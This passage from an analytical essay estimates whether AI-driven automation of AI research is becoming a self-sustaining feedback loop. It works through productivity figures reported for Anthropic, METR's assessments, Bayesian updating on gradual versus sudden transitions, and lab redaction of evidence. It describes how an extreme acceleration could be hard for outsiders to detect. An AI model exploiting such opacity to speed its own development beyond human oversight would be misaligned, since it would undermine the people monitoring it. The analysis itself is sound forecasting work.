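Here r is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is set at 1. k is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5. u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

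Nobody has measured u directly. Anthropic's engineers reported that an early version of Mythos made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think AI gave engineers little or no help in February 2025, so they spread that gain over the 16 index points since then. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain itself, although u is probably rising.

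That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1, the threshold drops to 7%, and 9% is enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since those estimates, and more effort for the same progress lowers r and raises the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

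The 9% figure may also be much too high, because research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity multiplies total effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That is only 3% per index point, about a fifth of what the condition requires. Naam similarly concludes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself.

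The same rule helps make sense of METR's interviews, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The cube root of 12 is 2.3, not far from METR's estimate of the speed-up in progress. A few months earlier, these staff had reported half that productivity gain. At 15% per point, research effort would have to double within about five index points, or two months at the recent pace, so the reported doubling in productivity over a few months is too slow.

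Cunningham and colleagues also explain how real acceleration could run out. If training a model takes two processes of equal cost and AI improves only one, making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient still doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think growth spurts that run out this way are likely. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms without getting better at most other work, and output would then hardly change. Holland's golden age is a historical example of real growth that ended.

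### How far to update

An observer has to allow for sudden transitions as well as gradual ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gradual transition and a sudden one each have a 10% chance. Suppose also that AI progress visibly speeds up in 70% of cases where a gradual transition is coming, and in 20% of cases where a sudden one or none is coming. The table shows the observer's resulting probabilities.

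| | Gradual transition | Sudden transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After seeing a speed-up | 28% | 8% | 36% |
| After seeing steady progress | 4% | 11% | 15% |

A speed-up has a ratio of 2.25 and steady progress has one of about 0.7. Steady progress mostly lowers the chance of a gradual transition and leaves the chance of a sudden one almost unchanged. If growth spurts are common enough that progress speeds up half the time even when no gradual transition is coming, the ratio for a speed-up falls to 1.2, and an observer who sees one puts the probability of a transition at only 23%.

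METR's horizons, Epoch's index, Anthropic's index and Anthropic engineers' opinions of Claude all concern many of the same models, so it is easy to count the same evidence several times. Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 20% to 56%. If all four reflect one underlying improvement, the probability should rise only to close to 27%. The agreement between published world population totals was weak evidence for the same reason.

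METR's findings about Anthropic probably justify a ratio above 1.5, partly because they surprised people. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is what a feedback loop would produce. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so it can't support a very large ratio.

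### Evidence that would count for more

The strongest evidence of a coming transition would be progress that keeps accelerating while chips and staff stay fixed. Without strong feedback, freezing training compute should cut the index's growth from about 17 points a year to about 7, and probably lower, because better algorithms have often needed more compute to produce gains. If such acceleration had a 50% chance of occurring with a transition coming and a 2% chance without one, the likelihood ratio would be 25, and observing it would raise a 20% probability of a transition to 86%. Companies are unlikely to hold chips and staff fixed on purpose, but a long chip shortage or an agreed limit on compute would create similar conditions.

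A randomised trial is more practical. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so a company could give each model to half of its research teams and compare how much they get done. A gain of 20% would put the feedback above their threshold, and a gain of 3% would put it far below. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show whether limited compute is holding research back.

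Some results would count heavily against a transition. If OpenAI keeps its 100-fold larger share of compute for coding models and its progress has not sped up after another year, something else must be limiting research. Another such result would be models that kept improving at checkable tasks while Naam's figures for OpenAI's ordinary research stayed flat.

People outside the companies can see little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that existing evidence is insufficient and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown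 Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

Some figures may be safer to share. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Outsiders could calculate r if they had several such series, along with figures for the compute and staff behind them. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on an estimate of r from 2024.
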